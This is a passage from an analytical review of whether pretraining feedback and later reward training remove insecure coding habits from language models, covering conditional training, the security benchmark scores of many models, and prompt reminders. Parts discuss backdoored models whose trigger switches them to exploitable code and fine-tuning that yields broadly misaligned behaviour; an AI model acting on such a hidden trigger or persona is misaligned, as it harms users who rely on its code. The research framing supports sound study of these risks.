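If later training mostly suppresses bad habits, scoring the data during pretraining might work better. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to reduce toxic text, personal information and violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide. The PEP 8 task is the closest to security because an automatic checker scored each line, much as a static analyser could.

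The most successful method overall was conditional training:

1. A scorer rates every sentence or line of the training data.
2. The researchers put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it, depending on the score.
3. The model learns to predict the text together with the markers.
4. When someone uses the model, the prompt begins with the "good" marker.

The model can therefore learn from poor code without imitating it by default. Korbak and colleagues also pretrained other models normally and introduced feedback only for the last half or the last tenth of the data. Feedback from the start gave better scores on all three tasks. For personal information, violations per character were 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback on the last half and 0.0023 on the last tenth. The advantage was smaller for Python style.

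The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because a model that received feedback from the start also received two to ten times as much of it. Korbak and colleagues link the improvement to the quantity of feedback. But late feedback used half or a tenth of the training data, far more than developers usually devote to later training, so the comparison favored late feedback in that respect.

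Early feedback also made models worse at coding. The gap in ability between these models and normally pretrained ones was wider on HumanEval than on the language tasks. Leaving low-scoring files out of the data produced the fewest style violations, and it was the only method that closed the gap when the model had 100 attempts at each problem.

Conditional training doesn't remove the bad behaviour either. It deliberately teaches the model both good and bad text, with a marker to tell them apart, so it is a little like a backdoor whose trigger the developer controls. Still, models trained this way resisted prompts designed to draw out toxic text and personal information better than models that received feedback late in training. Security would be harder than style, because whether a line is dangerous often depends on the rest of the program.

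### How closely implanted flaws resemble ordinary ones

Golechha and colleagues argue that an artificial example is most informative when the model acquires the behaviour in a way that could plausibly occur in practice. By that standard, the year-dependent backdoor is a good example of an attacker tampering with training but a poor example of an ordinary insecure pattern, because no accident in the training data would make a model write secure code in one year and exploitable code in the next.

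Flaws that nobody planted can still depend on context. Copilot's SQL suggestions, for example, were nearly always as safe or as flawed as the database function already in the file. Later training on short, clean requests could leave that dependence in place for the same reason that a backdoor survives safety training.

Mixed data can produce such conditional behaviour too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chats. The model behaved well on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled a coding task. Real training data is also mixed, so a model might reproduce accidental flaws in it only for particular kinds of file or request.

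Implanted behaviour may also rely on features the model learned from ordinary data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the features behind broad misbehaviour to web documents from pretraining, many of them stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning amplified these features. In Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o models, one such feature, called a toxic persona, was especially effective at switching the misbehaviour on and off.

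That may be why 120 examples were enough to reverse it. A few examples can switch off a single persona, but insecure code in public projects mostly comes from honest mistakes, so a model that learns from it may have no malicious persona to switch off. Different insecure patterns could be separate habits that each need their own examples. The security directions that Wendlinger and colleagues found across several programming languages suggest that these habits have something in common, but not that a hundred examples would correct them all.

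The length of exposure also differs, because ordinary insecure patterns appear throughout pretraining, whereas an implanted flaw usually comes from a short burst of fine-tuning at the end. In the Llama experiments, backdoors were generally harder to remove the longer the researchers had trained them in, which suggests that ordinary flaws could be even harder to remove. However, the pretraining data also contains many secure versions of the code, so later training can strengthen an alternative the model has already learned well.

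## What tests of released models show

Released models learned insecure patterns from public code, not from deliberately implanted flaws, and their developers then gave them heavy preference training and reinforcement learning. If ordinary rewards removed such patterns as a side effect, these models should seldom write them, but in October 2026 the average model in one well-known test still wrote a flaw in 38% of tasks. The newest models do better than their predecessors, though mainly on certain kinds of flaw, and the tests can't show whether rewards caused the improvement.

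### Veracode's 80 tasks

Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, has tested new models several times since July 2025. In each of the 80 tasks described in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the model completes an unfinished function using a comment that describes what the function should do. There is a secure and an insecure way to write each function, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode's own static analyser then checks the code.

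The tasks cover SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, with five tasks for each combination of flaw and language. Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) occurs when a web page displays a visitor's text without neutralising it, so the visitor can plant a script that runs in other people's browsers. Log injection (CWE-117) occurs when a program copies a user's text into its log with the line breaks intact, so an attacker can forge log entries.

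The average pass rate was 55% in Veracode's first report and 56% in July 2026 (Veracode, *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, 2026). The average reached 62% in October 2026, and Veracode (2026) announced that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

| Share of tasks passed | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 84% |
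| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Average of these four | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Published overall average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

Scores were already low in July 2025, when Veracode found that models passed 14% of the cross-site scripting tasks and 12% of the log injection tasks.

Nearly all the code now compiles, but code can compile without doing what it was meant to do. Veracode presents the result as a contrast between code that works and code that is secure, though its published method includes no functional tests. A function could therefore pass the security test because it leaves out the operations that might have made it vulnerable.

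### Did the models really improve?

The last two rows of the table should match, because each kind of flaw has the same number of tasks, but they don't. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, noticed the mismatch when he checked the figures in Veracode's post of 29 October. A three-point rise in one of four categories adds less than one point to the overall average, so it can't explain a six-point rise.

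The two sets of figures may cover different models. In July, coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), so they can't combine to give the 56% headline figure. The July leaderboard had 11 models, while Veracode had tracked more than 100 since the series began. If the breakdowns cover every model ever tested and the headline covers only the latest ones, the older models' scores would obscure most of the newer models' gains. Adding 18 models to a pool of 100 would raise the pool's cross-site scripting score from 15% to 18% only if the new models averaged about 35%. That would be a large improvement on one kind of flaw, but Veracode doesn't explain the weighting, so this is a guess.

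The set of models also grew from 11 to 18 between July and October, and Vonk notes that part of the rise may come from stronger models joining the list. Comparing models from the same company avoids this problem. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49% in the October 2025 test, which Veracode (2025) published that November. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% in July 2026, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, and Opus 5.5 then reached 73%, so Anthropic's improvement looks real. OpenAI's scores started higher and changed little over the same year, with 70% for GPT-5, 68% for GPT-5.5 and 73% for GPT-6-Sol.

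Veracode's press release describes 73% as a record that beat a "previous high of 68%". However, GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% a year earlier, and Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) mentions that score. The new score may not be higher. Passing 58 of 80 tasks gives 72.5%, the closest possible result to both 72% and 73%. If each model answered each task once, both could have passed 58 tasks, with the result rounded down one year and up the next.

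Veracode has a commercial interest in reporting that models write insecure code. Vonk notes that the October post also concludes that a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanner beats a top model without a scanner. This interest doesn't readily explain a reported improvement, but it could have influenced which flaws the company chose to test.

### Why log injection persists

Veracode attributes the split to models handling local patterns well but following data through a program poorly. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection on the line where the flaw would otherwise appear. To prevent cross-site scripting or log injection, the model has to identify which text came from a user, even if that text has passed through several functions.

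This can't be the whole explanation, because log injection is just as common when there is almost nothing to trace. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven companies on CWEval, whose tasks each ask for a single function. They ran every program against an attack instead of relying on an analyser. The rate of log injection stayed near the maximum in every family of models. The typical flaw in the Python programs was a line that wrote `f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"` to the log. An attacker can forge a log entry by putting a line break and a made-up timestamp in `msg`. The model could prevent this by replacing the line breaks in the same line of code.

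A better explanation may be that SQL and encryption libraries offer a well-known safe option, while most programs write to their logs without cleaning the text first. The model therefore has to add a step that most of its training data leaves out. The same study's results on signed tokens, which websites use to identify logged-in users, support this. The models were the same in each language, and only the libraries differed. Among working programs, 73% of those in Go and 71% of those in C failed to verify the signature properly, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm before it will read a token, so nearly all Python programs named one.

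Cross-site scripting is in between. Vonk explains that the safe version is often a simple substitution, such as setting a page element's `textContent` instead of its `innerHTML`, and modern web frameworks neutralise text by default. Newer training data probably contains more of this code, which could explain why models have started to do better on cross-site scripting but not on log injection. A model could learn to use either the substitution or the Python library without being rewarded for security.

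### Newer and older models under attack

Santos de Moura and colleagues compared three successive releases from each company, using 100 programs per task and prompts that didn't mention security. In every family, the newest flagship wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the oldest. The study focuses on the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that are also secure, which for the newest flagships ranges from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

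The gap can understate progress, because a model that solves more tasks has more working programs that can be counted as vulnerable. Dividing the gap by the share of programs that work gives the share of working code that is vulnerable. Google's gap shrank only from about 31 to 28 points between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not a statistically significant change. But the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, so the vulnerable share of working code fell from about 44% to 30%. That fall supports the optimistic view better than the change in the gap does. However, CWEval is public and comes with secure example solutions, which newer models may have seen in training.

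The researchers also estimated the chance that at least one of 50 attempts would both work and be secure. The gap was smaller on this measure in every family, so models can write a secure solution to some tasks on which their first attempt usually fails. Reinforcement learning would have secure answers to reward on those tasks.

In the second releases from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, though, secure answers became harder to find. The gaps at 50 attempts were 4 to 7 points wider than in the first releases, although the gaps at one attempt hardly changed. On some tasks, secure solutions had apparently become so rare that even 50 attempts would often miss them. From their analysis of GRPO, Rad and colleagues predict something similar when common solutions crowd out rarer ones that earn the same reward. But the companies changed much else between releases. Qwen's second model, unlike its first, was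 specialised for coding and did not reason before answering. All three families recovered in the next release.

Other flaws came back in the newest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro again wrote code that runs a user's text as a program, a flaw that had almost disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one search task, code from older Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek flagship models searched for the user's exact text, while code from the newest ones treated it as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings. An attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text being searched can choose a combination that takes extremely long to match. The newer code can do more, so people might well prefer it, or it might well pass more tests. These reversals don't fit the idea that training steadily removes insecure patterns.

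### Working code with old vulnerabilities

Models have made much less progress on security in larger projects. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 tasks from CyberSecEval and SusVibes. Many known flaws pass the functional tests in these benchmarks. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that 83% to 95% of the answers worked, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw the task targeted. On one benchmark, the model with the most correct code was the least secure. Checkmarx, which sells security tools, funded the study but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

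Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), a team from academia and industry, got similar results with newer agents and broader tasks in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They made three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages by removing a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, and asked agents to rewrite what was missing. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a real attack on it succeeded. The six agents passed the functional tests on 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks, but wrote code that was both working and secure on only 16% to 25%.

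Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 25.1%, even though it lost some attempts to Anthropic's content-safety filter. All the scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately hard. Every task comes from code where people had written a vulnerability, and the researchers favoured public vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects. The scores therefore don't show how often these agents write flaws in everyday work.

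The functional tests can miss security flaws. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, was asked to rewrite a Java service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. The agent wrote 207 lines, compiled the project and made 33 checks of its own, which helped it find and fix a bug with corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used a general YAML loader that lets the uploaded file create arbitrary Java objects. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe loader on the same task.

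But when security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each of those two agents, they found that both tended to reproduce a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. Kabanov likewise found that models repeated flaws that had been publicly documented before their training. The audit shows that at least some insecure code learned from public projects survives all the training that a leading company gives its models, but not how often models reproduce it, because the experts looked only at failures.

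Agents were also at least as secure overall when rebuilding a large part of the project as when filling in a single function. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent building a whole module chooses its own design, whereas the code around a missing function can lead it to repeat the original mistake. Agents may therefore still depend in some way on the surrounding code, as Pearce and colleagues observed with Copilot in 2021.

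### GPT-5 and the effect of reasoning

The largest difference between related models in Veracode's series came in October 2025. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, scored 70%, while GPT-5-chat, which does not, scored 52%. Veracode attributed the difference to "reasoning alignment", meaning that the model evaluates its output in several steps before producing code. OpenAI's models also improved in Santos de Moura's attack tests, where the gap was about 20 points narrower for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, the largest improvement in the study.

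Reasoning while writing the code is probably not the main cause, because other reasoning models did not benefit as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons, but Veracode gave it only 59%. Across the models in the July 2026 report, reasoning models averaged 56% and the rest 51%, a difference of 5 points instead of 18. DeepSeek's models also improved with reasoning off. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran three successive flagships that way, and the gap still narrowed by 9 points.

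OpenAI may instead have trained GPT-5 on more examples of secure code, or rewarded security directly, and done less of this for the chat version. The explanation that most favours ordinary rewards is that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers taught GPT-5 to look for mistakes in general, and this habit carried over to security. The two scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because the models may differ in much more than whether they reason.

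Changing how much a model reasons without changing its weights is a cleaner test. When Kabanov asked models to reason harder, their code became no more secure, and they produced only half as many working solutions. In several cases the exact defence appeared in a model's planning notes, but the model still wrote the vulnerable code. In *Decalage* (2026), a study of four small code models, a security instruction more than doubled the share of reasoning that dealt with validation, resource handling and threats, but here too the code often lacked the checks mentioned in the reasoning.

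Reasoning helped more when Kabanov gave it a specific purpose. Having the model first write a threat model (a list of likely attacks and defences) raised the share of working and secure answers to between 43% and 49%. Adding a security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%. These steps used four to five times as much computation as writing the code alone.

### Asking for secure code

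A security reminder in the prompt also leaves the weights unchanged, so any improvement shows how much of a model's ability to write secure code goes unused by default. Wu and colleagues repeated their test on four models with one extra prompt sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Works | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with reminder |
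|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the models, the reminder greatly increased the number of secure solutions with almost no loss of working code. That weakens the idea that current models have to choose between security and working code. The secure share of GPT-5.6-Sol's working code rose from 28% to 53%, which multiplies the odds of secure code by about 2.9. By the odds formula, a reward gap of only about 1.1β would have the same effect. The comparison is rough because it pools many tasks, but it suggests that even a small, consistent reward for security could noticeably change what these models write by default.

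Other tests found much smaller effects. A simple instruction to follow security best practice raised Kabanov's results on repository tasks by 1 to 8 points. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested five older models on 50 prompts and found that a security instruction lowered the average flaw rate from 64.8% to 60.8%, though Llama 3.3 70B got slightly worse. Memory allocation flaws hardly changed, while authentication and cryptography improved a little. These studies differed in the wording of the instruction, the tasks and the age of the models, so no single figure describes the effect of a reminder.

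Reminders also do little when the defence depends on a policy that the request doesn't state. Without a reminder, the six agents in Wu's study secured 34% of the memory-safety tasks, 2% of those about server-side request forgery, and fewer than 1% of those about exposing private information. In server-side request forgery, an attacker tricks a server into fetching an address it shouldn't. The last two categories remained near the bottom with the reminder. Careful programming includes bounds checks, but deciding which data to withhold requires knowing who will use the program. A security grader given only the code might lack that information too.

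*SecPI* (2026) tries to make models write secure code without a reminder. It starts from the premise that reasoning models write vulnerabilities about as often as other models but can avoid them effectively when told to. The researchers prompted a reasoning model to think about security, collected its reasoning, and trained a model to produce the same kind of reasoning without the prompt. They report that the effect carried over to other kinds of flaw and other programming languages. Because the training used imitation, its success would show that security can become a default, but not whether ordinary rewards would have that effect.

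### Why none of this isolates the effect of reward

A new release can differ from the previous one in its pretraining data, size, fine-tuning examples and rewards at once. None of these studies compares a released model with its own version from just before reinforcement learning, and a pass rate after training is hard to interpret without the rate before it. For example, GPT-6-Sol's published pass rate on Veracode's tasks is 73%, which means later training helped if its base model would have passed 50% and did harm if it would have passed 80%.

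The companies' choice of what to reward also matters. Veracode argues that training feedback doesn't typically include security. John Smith, a Veracode executive, writes in *Why LLMs are plateauing* (2026) that developers have put significant effort into correctness and paid less attention to security. Both are outside judgements about how other companies train their models.

Some model builders have a similar suspicion. Several of Wu's co-authors work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and their paper suggests that because the field concentrates on training agents to pass tests, agents may secure code only as a side effect of writing it well. They raise this possibility about the field as a whole and don't describe how Alibaba trained Qwen. If a company did use a security grader, its models' progress wouldn't be evidence that ordinary rewards make code more secure.

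The flaws that persist are more informative about the effect of rewards than the ones that became rarer. Parameterised queries are common in tutorials and libraries, so models could have learned them without any help from rewards. Log injection has stayed near the maximum across three releases from each of seven companies, so whatever rewards those companies used did not remove this pattern. Secure logging may have earned no more reward than insecure logging, or the models may have written the secure version too rarely for reinforcement learning to reward it.
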